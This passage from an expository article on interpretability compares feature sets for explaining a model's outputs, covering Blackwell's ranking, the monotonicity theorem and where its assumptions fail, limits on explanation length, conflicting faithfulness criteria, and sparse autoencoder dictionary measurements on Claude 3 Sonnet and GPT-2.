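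How the theorem applies to features depends on what counts as the unknown state. If the state is the whole input, B's feature values are a garbling of A's exactly when A refines B, so the theorem ranks sets of features just as refinement does. If the state is only M's output, the theorem can also rank some sets that refinement cannot.

In particular, it ranks "a differs from b" above the pair a and c for predicting M. When a differs from b, the garbling tosses a fair coin and reports "a = 1, c = 1" on heads. On tails, or when a equals b, it reports one of the other three combinations of a and c at random. For each output of M, the reports occur exactly as often as the true values of a and c, so they are equally good evidence about M's output, although they often differ from the actual bits. The single feature is therefore at least as good as the pair for every loss that depends only on the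 answer and M's output, even though it has half as many cells.

*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) gives a third equivalent form of the theorem, in terms of what someone believes after seeing the result. With a and c, the probability that M outputs 1 is 1/2 three-quarters of the time and 1 otherwise. With "a differs from b", it is 1/4 half the time and 1 the other half. The average is 5/8 in both cases, but the second set is more spread out. Splitting each 1/2 in the first set into a mixture of 1/4 and 1 that averages 1/2 produces the second.

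Cheng and Kim note that a quality measure that averages some function of these probabilities is consistent with Blackwell's ranking exactly when the function is convex, meaning that its value at the average of two probabilities is never above the average of its values at those two. Accuracy meets this condition, as do squared error and entropy once their signs are reversed so that higher is better.

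Immorlica and colleagues observe that the ranking shows which measurement is better but not by how much. Cheng and Kim add that it leaves many pairs unranked, because one measurement must be at least as good as the other in every decision problem. Two partitions always have a join, but *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that two noisy measurements need not have a least informative measurement that is at least as good as both.

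### Merging outputs before comparing features

A researcher may simplify a model's output before scoring features, for example by merging several classes into one. Rauh and colleagues show that this can change which feature looks better.

One example in the paper has three equally common classes, 0, 1 and 2. Feature U is 0 on class 0 and 1 on classes 1 and 2. Feature V is 1 on class 2 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 on each of the other two classes. Suppose the researcher merges classes 0 and 1. Both features are then 1 half the time on the merged class and always 1 on class 2, so they predict the simplified output equally well.

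Suppose someone can place a bet that wins 1 on class 1, loses 1 on class 2 and pays nothing on class 0. Someone who knows only U gains nothing on average, because the class is 0 when U is 0, and a win and a loss are equally likely when U is 1. Someone who knows V can choose to bet only when V is 0, which rules out class 2. V is 0 a third of the time, and the bet wins half of those times, so the average gain is 1/6.

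This is surprising because V contains less information about the class by the usual measure, roughly 0.25 bits against 0.92 for U. Much of U's information identifies class 0, where the bet pays nothing. Rauh and colleagues also show that adding a little more noise to V would make U strictly better on the merged classes, while V would still be better for the bet. A comparison made on a simplified output therefore may not hold for the full output.

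When one partition refines another, the finer one can't give a worse explanation, because we can copy any readout from the coarser partition to the finer one. The copy gives the same answer on every input, so it does equally well on the full output and on any simplified version.

### Averages and single predictions

The monotonicity theorem compares the best losses over all inputs, so a finer partition can still give a worse account of a single prediction. For example, M outputs 0 on 110. With no features, all eight inputs are in one cell, and M outputs 0 on 3/8 of them. Adding feature a shrinks the cell containing 110 to the four inputs that start with 1. Of these, only 110 has output 0, so the share drops to 1/4. Adding b raises it to 1/2, and adding c raises it to 1.

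Adding *a* raises this share by 1/8 on five of the eight inputs and lowers it by 1/8 on the other three, so the average rises from 17/32 to 18/32. When a cell splits, the share of inputs with a given output still averages to its original value across the parts, so if it rises in one part it must fall in another. The overall average cannot fall, because more of the inputs with that output lie in the parts where the share rises.

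Bassan and colleagues prove this for sets of input features in general. They call the share for one input a local score and its average over all inputs a global score. Adding a feature to the set can lower a local score, but it never lowers the global score, whatever the input distribution and even if the features depend on one another. They find the same contrast for scores that measure how often a prediction changes when the chosen features vary and the rest stay fixed.

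The difference matters for finding short explanations. Suppose a search starts with all the features and removes one at a time, stopping when removing any one more would take the score below a chosen threshold. For the global score, removing several of the remaining features at once would also take it below the threshold, so no smaller subset of them reaches it.

This reasoning fails for the local score. For example, on the input 110 with a threshold of 3/8, a search that starts by removing c is left with a and b, which score 1/2. Removing either one would lower the score to 1/4, so the search stops, even though the empty set scores 3/8 and would have been enough. This cannot happen at a threshold of 1, because if every input in a cell has the same output, the same is true of every smaller cell inside it.

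Bassan and colleagues show that, for a neural network and a finite data set, an algorithm can always find in polynomial time a global explanation from which no features can be dropped. No polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for local explanations unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Even global explanations of this kind may not be unique. If a model outputs the majority vote of three fair, independent bits, any two bits have a global score of 3/4 and any single bit scores 5/8. At a threshold of 3/4, all three pairs are equally good explanations, and each is minimal because removing either bit lowers the score below the threshold. Bassan and colleagues show that the number of minimal explanations for a majority vote grows exponentially with the number of bits. At a threshold of 1, a model always has exactly one minimal global explanation.

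*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) refines a simplified copy of the network rather than the input features. The method merges neurons that behave alike, and the copy returns a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. If fixing a set of input features guarantees the predicted class in the copy, it also does so in the original. The reverse can fail because the copy's ranges may be too wide to settle the class. As the copy becomes more detailed, the set of fixed features, which serves as the explanation, can shrink but never grow, and the guarantee holds at every stage.

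### What the theorem assumes

The monotonicity theorem rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

- The readout can be any rule. The proof needs a readout from the finer features that copies any readout from the coarser ones, and a restricted family, such as linear rules, may not contain it.
- The reader knows the input distribution and how often the model gives each output in each cell. Someone who estimates these rates from a sample has less data per cell as the cells get smaller.
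- Length has no cost. The theorem treats a table with a thousand entries as no worse than one with two, although a person could use only the shorter one.
- One measure of quality applies to both sets of features, with the same target, the same loss and the same weight for each input.

An average of accuracy over cells must weight each cell by its share of the inputs, or finer features can appear to be worse. With "a differs from b", the best accuracy is 1 in one cell and 3/4 in the other, and the plain average is 7/8. Adding the feature "a and b are both 1" splits the less accurate cell into two, with accuracies of 1 and 1/2. The best readout is still right on 7/8 of inputs, but the plain average over the three cells falls to 5/6 because it gives cells of different sizes the same weight.

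## When finer features give worse explanations

Few real readers meet all the assumptions of the monotonicity theorem. When an assumption fails, the finer of two feature sets can give the worse explanation, even for a model as small as M.

### Readers with a limited readout

Suppose a reader may consult only one feature before predicting M's output. If the features are a and b, the reader can predict correctly on 5/8 of inputs with either one, which is no better than always answering 1. If the feature is "a differs from b", the reader can predict correctly on 7/8. A reader who could combine a and b would do at least as well, because the partition made by a and b refines the one made by "a differs from b".

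The proof fails at the step that uses the finer features to reproduce a readout of the coarser ones. To reproduce "answer 1 when a differs from b", the reader must look at both a and b, which the restriction forbids. The theorem still holds for a restricted reader if they can reproduce every readout they could use with the coarser features from the finer ones without breaking the restriction. This condition is met when a researcher adds new features to the old ones and the reader is free to ignore the additions, but it can fail when finer features replace coarser ones.

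The harm also depends on the loss function. Under squared loss, the best weighted sum of a and b is 3/8 + a/4 + b/4. Its error is 13/64, more than twice the 6/64 error achievable with the feature "a differs from b". But if the reader only has to answer 0 or 1, answering 1 whenever a + b is at least 1 is right on 7/8 of inputs, and using a and b is no longer a disadvantage.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the reader into a measure. They start from the set of readouts that a reader is able to use, which must include the option of ignoring the features. The usable information is then

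(lowest log loss without the features) − (lowest log loss with the features),

where both minimums are over the permitted readouts. If the reader can use every readout, this equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing features can never increase their mutual information with the output, but it can increase their usable information. The table gives both for M, in bits.

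| Reader | a and b | "a differs from b" |
|---|---|---|
| Can use any readout | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Can consult one feature | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Decrypting a message is a more extreme case. It adds no information for someone with the computing power to break the cipher, but everyone else can read the message only after it is decrypted. A coarse feature can likewise be useful because it saves the reader some computation. But if features were judged only by how much computation they save, the best one would be the model's own output, which explains nothing.

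*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) builds the reader's limits into the definition of interpretability. Its "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to assign each concept a value, and limited time to combine them. A model is interpretable for this user if each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user, if fixing the concepts fixes the output, and if the model combines concepts only in ways the user can reason about. The second requirement is the condition that the model is constant on each cell, and the third restricts the readout. For example, a rule with a thousand conditions could meet the second requirement but fail the third.

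Barbiero and colleagues argue that models can meet all three requirements without losing accuracy, and report that language models they designed this way matched opaque ones. The designer of a new model can choose how it combines concepts, but someone explaining an existing network cannot, so the counterexample with a and b still applies to them.

### How many questions a reader needs

A reader who can combine a few features at a time is more realistic than one who can consult only one. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) use decision trees to study such readers in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the earlier answers. Its depth is the largest number of questions in any such series.

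The definitions concern a yes-or-no classifier and a base class, the set of questions a decision tree may use. A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with the classifier on an input drawn from some distribution. The classifier is approximable if, for every distribution and every error level ε above zero, some finite tree has an error of at most ε. It is interpretable if one function f also limits the depth, so that for every distribution, a tree of depth f(ε) is enough once ε is small enough. It is uniformly interpretable if, for some f, a tree of depth f(ε) is enough for every distribution and every ε.

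The required depth could in principle grow at many rates as the error shrinks, such as logarithmically or polynomially. Bressan and colleagues prove that none of these intermediate rates occurs when the base class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the questions can label in every possible way. (For straight cuts across a plane it is 3.) Exactly one of three cases then holds, and they illustrate each with a classifier that outputs 1 inside a disc:

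- **The classifier is not approximable.** Suppose the disc has radius 1 and is centred at (0, 0), and the questions concern only horizontal position. The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) get the same answers, but only the first is in the disc. If each occurs half the time, every tree is wrong half the time. This is within-cell error again.
- **It is approximable but not interpretable.** If the questions can use any straight line, a tree can cut the plane into small polygons and approximate the disc as closely as desired. But the number of polygons grows as the inputs crowd towards the edge of the disc, and no function of ε limits the depth for every distribution.
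- **It is uniformly interpretable at a constant depth.** Suppose no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the disc. A polygon can then surround the disc without leaving the ring, and one question per side separates the inside from the outside with no error. If the ring is 0.1 wide, a regular octagon fits. If it is 0.01 wide, a regular polygon needs 23 sides.

Another of their examples shows that features can separate every input and still be nearly useless to a reader with limited time. The inputs are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the classifier outputs 0 only on the input 0. The reader can ask only "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, questions that together separate every pair of inputs. Suppose 0 occurs half the time and the numbers from 1 to n share the other half equally. After d questions, the lowest possible error is 1/2 − d/(2n). With n = 1,000 and ten questions, it is 0.495, barely better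 than guessing. The reader in the monotonicity theorem, who has no time limit, would make no errors.

### Why a weak guarantee on depth implies a constant one

The proof depends on the weak requirement that some fixed number of questions, d, is always enough to do slightly better than guessing. This means there must be a fixed γ > 0 such that, under every input distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/2 − γ.

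Suppose first that no such d exists. Then for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth have an error above 1/2 − γ. Given any proposed depth limit f, Bressan and colleagues mix infinitely many of these distributions. The nth has weight 2⁻ⁿ and is chosen so that every tree of depth f(εₙ) has an error above 1/2 − γ on it, where εₙ = 2⁻ⁿ(1/2 − γ). A tree with an error of at most εₙ on the mixture has an error of at most 1/2 − γ on the nth distribution, so it must be deeper than f(εₙ). The limit f therefore fails at arbitrarily small errors. Since f could be any function, the classifier is not interpretable.

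Now suppose such a d does exist. The construction of an accurate tree has four steps.

1. Take a finite set of inputs and imagine a game in which one player chooses a distribution over them and the other chooses a tree of depth d. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player has a random mixture of trees that is right on each input with probability at least 1/2 + γ, whichever input comes up.
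2. Draw r trees from this mixture and take a majority vote. If r is large enough, some draw gives a vote that is right on every input in the set. Because the VC dimension is finite, the r required does not depend on how many inputs the set contains.
3. Join the r trees into one by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, and so on. The result computes the vote and has a depth of at most rd.
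4. Choose the finite set to be so representative of the full distribution that every tree of depth rd has nearly the same error on both. The joined tree makes no errors on the set, so it has an error of at most ε on the distribution.

A smaller ε requires a larger set in the last step but not a deeper tree, so the depth stays at rd. The tree may still change with ε. If the base class has infinite VC dimension, a different construction gives a depth of at most (d/2γ²) ln(1/2ε), and it is not known whether a constant depth is always possible.

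A tree of constant depth can still be far too deep for a person to read. If single questions are right 60% of the time (d = 1, γ = 0.1), the logarithmic formula gives a limit of 196 questions for an error of 1%. Any function of n bits is in the constant case, since a tree can test all n bits. M is in this case, with a depth of 3, if the questions are a, b and c, but it is not approximable if they are only a and b. The result rules out slow growth in depth, but it does not identify which networks have readable trees. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how to find the trees or how much data this would take.

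### Real-valued features

Many features that researchers take from networks are real numbers, such as the position of an input's activations along a direction. Two inputs have exactly the same value along a direction only if the direction is perpendicular to the difference between their activations. A finite set of inputs with distinct activations has finitely many pairs, so a single random direction gives every input its own cell with probability 1. In theory, the best readout from that direction predicts the network perfectly on these inputs, but the readout is just a list of every input with its output.

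For example, the numbers s = 4a + 2b + c and t = a + 2b + 4c each assign a different integer between 0 and 7 to each of M's inputs. M's outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 in order of s, and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 in order of t. Each number gives every input its own cell, which is the finest possible partition, so comparing their cells cannot show which is the better feature.

One fix is to limit the readout. If the readout must output 1 above a single threshold and 0 below it, s gives the right output on 7/8 of inputs and t on 6/8. With three thresholds, both give the right output on every input. The comparison can therefore distinguish the features, but its result depends on the limit chosen.

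The other repair is to treat two values as matching if they differ by no more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, s = 5 matches s = 6 and s = 6 matches s = 7, but s = 5 does not match s = 7. Cells require a transitive relation, in which x matches z whenever x matches y and y matches z, so matching within a tolerance does not give a partition. Merging all inputs linked by a chain of matches would put all eight inputs of M in one cell.

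Each input still has a neighbourhood of inputs that match it, but these neighbourhoods overlap. Some of the earlier results carry over. M's output is certain on an input if the whole neighbourhood has the same output, which is true for 000, 011 and 100 but not for the other five inputs. Each pair of matching inputs also has a lower limit on error. Suppose a readout changes by at most δ between matching inputs, and the model outputs 0 on one and 1 on the other. The two errors then add up to at least 1 − δ, so one of them is at least (1 − δ)/2. If δ is zero, this is the familiar case of two inputs in one cell. The best answer for a cell does not carry over, because an answer that suits one neighbourhood also constrains the answers in those that overlap it.

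Rounding restores a partition, but it separates some values that are very close together and merges others that are further apart. Rounding also makes it harder to judge whether one partition is finer than another. Grouping the values of s in blocks of four gives the partition made by a, and halving those blocks gives the partition made by a and b, which refines it. Blocks of three (0 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 7) are narrower than blocks of four but do not refine them. If the model outputs a, blocks of four predict its output perfectly and blocks of three are wrong on one input in eight.

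### Learning the readout from a sample

So far we have assumed that the reader knows how often the model outputs 1 in each cell. In practice, someone has to estimate this from examples, and k yes-or-no features can produce as many as 2ᵏ cells.

Suppose a cell has probability q, the model outputs 1 on a share p of its inputs, and the reader has N examples in total. About qN of them fall in the cell. Their average output r varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/(qN), and under squared loss an answer of r costs (r − p)² more than the best answer. The cell therefore adds, on average,

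q × p(1 − p)/(qN) = p(1 − p)/N

to the overall error. The probability of the cell cancels out, so a rare cell costs as much as a common one. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, K cells add at most about K/(4N). The approximation requires several examples in each cell.

With 10,000 examples and k = 10, there are up to 1,024 cells with about ten examples each, and the estimation error is at most about 0.026. With k = 20, there are up to 1,048,576 cells. If they are equally likely, the examples occupy about 9,950 of them, and 99% of new inputs fall in a cell with no examples.

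This can easily outweigh the benefit of finer features. Suppose 20 features determine the output exactly, while with only the first ten, 10% of the inputs in each cell have the less common output. The within-cell error is then 0 for the 20 features and 0.09 for the ten. Estimation adds about 0.009 for the ten features, for a total error of about 0.10. With 20 features, the reader has to guess on 99% of inputs. If both outputs are equally common overall and the reader answers 1/2 on unseen cells, the total error is about 0.25. If the reader must instead pick one output, they are right about 90% of the time with ten features and about half the time with 20.

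Measuring the error on the same examples used to compute the cell averages would hide the problem. With 20 features, only about 48 pairs of examples share a cell, so the table of averages reproduces nearly all 10,000 outputs exactly, and the finer features appear almost perfect. The table's poor predictions show up only on new examples.

The relevant count is the number of cells that inputs reach, which can be far below 2ᵏ. If each of 20 features is independently active on 1% of inputs, then 98% of inputs have at most one active feature, and these occupy only 21 cells. Sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries can be very large, also activate only a few features at a time, although many different combinations can still occur.

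The reader also does not have to give every cell its own answer. Someone with all 20 features could use only the first ten and do exactly as well as before. Finer features cause harm here because the reader does not know in advance which cells to merge. Restricting the readout was harmful earlier, but it can help here by reducing how much must be estimated. A weighted sum of 20 features has only 21 numbers to estimate, so 10,000 examples are plenty, though even the best weighted sum may predict poorly.

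### The price of a longer explanation

Even a reader with unlimited data may prefer a shorter explanation. Suppose we add to the squared error a fixed penalty for each cell in the table the reader has to learn. For M, "a differs from b" has an error of 6/64 with two cells, a and b have 4/64 with four cells, and all three bits have no error with eight. If the penalty per cell is less than 1/64, the three bits have the lowest total. If it is between 1/64 and 9/64, "a differs from b" has the lowest total. The pair a and b is never the only choice with the lowest total, although it is finer than "a differs from b" and coarser than all three bits.

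Length can also be measured by the number of features needed to guarantee a single decision, rather than by the number of cells, as Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) do in *Interpretable DNFs*. In a majority vote of five bits, any three bits that agree guarantee the result, but a decision tree for the whole vote must have a depth of five.

They also prove that short explanations of individual decisions limit the length of a complete description. If k features are enough to guarantee each decision of a yes-or-no classifier, then at most kᵏ rules, each with at most k conditions, describe exactly when it outputs 1, regardless of the number of input features. The limit is 27 rules for k = 3 but 823,543 for k = 7, and for every k some classifiers need all kᵏ. A person could therefore understand every individual decision even when the complete description of the model is too long to read.

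Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to every form of explanation, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that if an explanation's complexity is well below the model's, the two must differ on at least one input. This follows from the definition, because if they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, and the model's complexity could be no greater than the explanation's. The theorem guarantees only one input where they differ, so an explanation that is wrong on one input in a trillion satisfies it, and most people would be content with that. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so there is also no general way to check how much less complex an explanation is than the model.

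Rao also gives limits on the size of the error, but they need correcting. One is that if a model assigns 0 or 1 at random to each of the 2ⁿ n-bit inputs, then almost certainly every explanation more than slightly shorter than 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that lists the outputs for 60% of inputs and answers 0 on the rest needs little more than 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits and is wrong on only about 20% of inputs. The proof's counting argument works for explanations shorter than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. Even then, it applies to models with no pattern in their outputs, and a network that performs well on new inputs has learned some pattern.

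Rao also considers Lipschitz models of d real inputs, whose outputs cannot change too steeply. He divides the inputs into small cubes and records one output for each, which gives a description whose length grows exponentially with d. This shows that an explanation of that length is enough, but not that it is necessary. Rao's claim that every Lipschitz model needs an exponentially long explanation is false, because a model that always outputs 0 is Lipschitz and has a very short exact explanation. Some Lipschitz models do need long descriptions, since there are too many different models for short programs to describe them all, but this does not show whether a particular network is one of them.

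Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They allow its outputs to be random and call an explanation of its behaviour on an input completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the probability of every output from it, to any precision. Averaged over inputs, and apart from a constant and a logarithmic term,

log loss + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output given the input.

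Suzuki and Wang argue that someone with the explanation can compute the model's probabilities, and a standard code then describes the correct output in about as many bits as the log loss. The explanation and the code together produce the correct output from the input, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does this. They conclude that a complex environment, a good model, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

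The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can contain the correct output, so the complexity on the right is never much more than the length of that output. The inequality therefore requires almost nothing of an explanation for a yes-or-no classifier, and at most about 2,000 characters for a written answer of that length. An explanation of the whole model must be about as long as the longest explanation for any one input, but this raises the requirement only to roughly the length of one long output.

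Suzuki and Wang also point out that a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, while someone reading nonstop for a year would get through about 4 billion. This rules out the parameters as a readable explanation, but a much shorter complete description might exist. They leave partly faithful explanations, which include nearly all practical ones, to future work. The inequality does not limit an explanation of M that uses only a and b, for instance, because that explanation is not completely faithful.

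### Disagreement about what counts as better

The monotonicity theorem compares two feature sets by one measure. Researchers use many measures to evaluate explanations of single predictions, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria the paper compares apply to the features that an explanation singles out as important. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only those features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are deleted, so higher is better.

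The two can conflict in M. Suppose we explain why M outputs 1 on the input 111, and we delete a bit by setting it to 0.

| Features named as important | Input with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Input with these deleted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100, output 1 | 0 | 011, output 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 110, output 0 | 1 | 001, output 0 | 1 |

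Adding b makes the explanation as bad as possible by sufficiency and as good as possible by comprehensiveness. Replacing the deleted bits with random values makes the scores less extreme, but the two criteria still conflict. The monotonicity theorem does not apply to either criterion, because neither measures the average loss of the best readout.

A third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a numerical score. It compares the total score of the deleted features with the actual change in the model's output, and averages the squared difference over a chosen set of deletions. On 111, deleting c alone changes M's output, but deleting a or b alone does not. If the deletions remove one bit at a time, infidelity therefore favours an explanation that gives all the credit to c over one that gives it all to a. If the only deletion removes a and b together, the output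 changes and infidelity favours the explanation that credits a. In both cases, comprehensiveness favours c and sufficiency favours a.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that requiring an explanation to be accurate does not determine these choices, so they must depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to people they turn down for credit, listing the principal reasons for the decision. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing these reasons and found that the notice's purpose justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

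## Larger feature dictionaries in language models: the measurements

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of under a thousand to tens of millions of features. The larger dictionaries do better on some measures and worse on others. By contrast, if every larger dictionary refined the smaller ones, a reader who could use any readout would always do at least as well with the largest.

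### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list x of n activations from one layer of a network. Its encoder computes a value for each of m features,

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. A feature is active when its value is above zero. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature and a constant d₀, and it rebuilds the activations as

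x̂ = d₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ.

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ(x)‖dₘ‖).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The rest penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero on any one input, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every value and lengthening every direction to match. Other designs keep only the k largest values on each input, or set a value to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.

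For a language model, an input is a text up to a given token (a word or part of a word). If we use exact feature values, almost every input gets its own cell, as is usual with real-valued features. If we record only which features are active, inputs with the same active features share a cell. This on/off partition is closer to how researchers use a dictionary, since they name each feature after the texts that activate it.

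### Why a larger dictionary need not refine a smaller one

Researchers usually train dictionaries of different sizes separately, and the loss doesn't compare them. A larger dictionary can therefore lose a distinction that a smaller one makes, just as the features a and c fail to separate two inputs that "a differs from b" separates. Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Rumbelow (2026) notes in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the random seed is enough to change the features a sparse autoencoder learns.

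A larger dictionary can also keep every distinction and still be harder to use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

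The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine combined features. Suppose "blue" and "square" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1. For a blue square, the penalty is 2λ with two separate features and √2 × λ, about 1.41λ, with a single feature for the sum of the two directions, which reconstructs the activations equally well.

Both dictionaries divide the inputs into the same nine cells, so each refines the other, and a reader who can combine features loses no information by switching. A reader who consults only one feature can lose accuracy. If the nine combinations are equally common, the small dictionary's "blue" feature identifies blue objects perfectly, while the best single feature in the larger dictionary is right on 7/9 of inputs, compared with 6/9 for always answering "not blue". The larger dictionary is better for finding blue squares with a single feature, because only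 it has a feature for them.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

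Many of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. These "dead" features made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Going from 1 million to 34 million features therefore increased the number of live features only about elevenfold, to roughly 12 million. A working feature for a very rare concept could appear dead in a sample of that size.

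Some features in the larger dictionaries subdivided features from the smaller ones, while others had no counterpart there. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. A group of features about earthquakes appeared in the two larger dictionaries, but no nearby feature in the smallest seemed related.

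To test which concepts the dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues gave the model short phrases naming a known concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five most active features on the last token and had the model describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether a description singled out the concept. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all.

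Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often its name appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its name appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance.

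A dictionary can distinguish a concept that has no feature of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The coverage test measures what a reader can learn from one feature at a time, so the on/off partition may separate many more concepts than the test counts.

### New features and divided features

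Leask and colleagues compared dictionary sizes more systematically, using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The table shows four of them. Replacing the layer's activations with zeros badly damages the network's predictions of the next token. "Loss recovered" is the share of that damage avoided by using the dictionary's reconstruction instead of zeros.

| Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
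|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

Each increase in dictionary size improves both quality measures, with diminishing returns. A dictionary 128 times larger cuts the reconstruction error by 58% and the remaining damage from 8.5% to 2%. These scores use one readout, the decoder followed by the rest of the network, so they do not show that any single feature became more useful.

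Leask and colleagues tested what the extra features do by moving them one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and the feature should replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

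Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's features by how closely their decoder directions matched any direction in the smaller one. This similarity predicted the result of stitching well, though not perfectly. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. The other 879 represented information that the smallest dictionary already captured.

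One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error is 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary.

However, better reconstruction does not always mean a finer partition. Suppose a layer stores a, b and "a differs from b" along three perpendicular directions, and a dictionary has features for a and b only. Its decoder can only add directions, so it cannot reconstruct the third property from the other two. Adding a feature for "a differs from b" would reduce the reconstruction error, and stitching would classify it as new. But a and b already determine its value, so no cell of the partition would split.

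Some features in the larger dictionaries closely matched several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one large dictionary. This second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and other topics.

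A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features from a dictionary of 3,072 learned by ordinary training.

The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what the features contain did not divide this way. The decomposition also does not describe when features are active. Other famous German scientists might activate all the same parts as Einstein, so the parts may not separate everything that the original feature does. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They tested only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

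### Feature absorption

Feature splitting produces features that are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a less visible problem, in which a general feature does not activate on some of the cases it seems to describe because a more specific feature activates instead.

They demonstrated it with artificial activations made from four perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each of four properties. When the properties occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four. They then made property 1 occur only when property 0 did, just as "is the word *short*" occurs only with "starts with S". Property 0 was present on 25% of inputs and property 1 on 5%.

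The feature for property 0 was now active only when property 1 was absent. The feature for property 1 had a decoder direction equal to the sum of both properties' directions, so it could reconstruct the activations by itself when both were present. By the same calculation as for blue squares, this lowers the loss by about 0.59λ on each input with both properties, without worsening reconstruction. This arrangement would fail if property 1 could occur without property 0, because the decoder would then add property 0's direction to inputs that lack that property.

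Absorption leaves this partition unchanged. Ignoring the two independent properties, there are three cells before and after: neither property, property 0 only, and both. A reader who treats either feature as a sign of property 0 is always right, but one who relies on the general feature alone misses a fifth of the cases. If a larger dictionary had specific features for four non-overlapping subsets, each covering a fifth of the cases, and all four were absorbed, the general feature would be active on only a fifth of the inputs it appears to describe.

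Chanin and colleagues tested whether features track the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the best-matching feature. Averaged over the letters, none of the autoencoders did as well as the probes.

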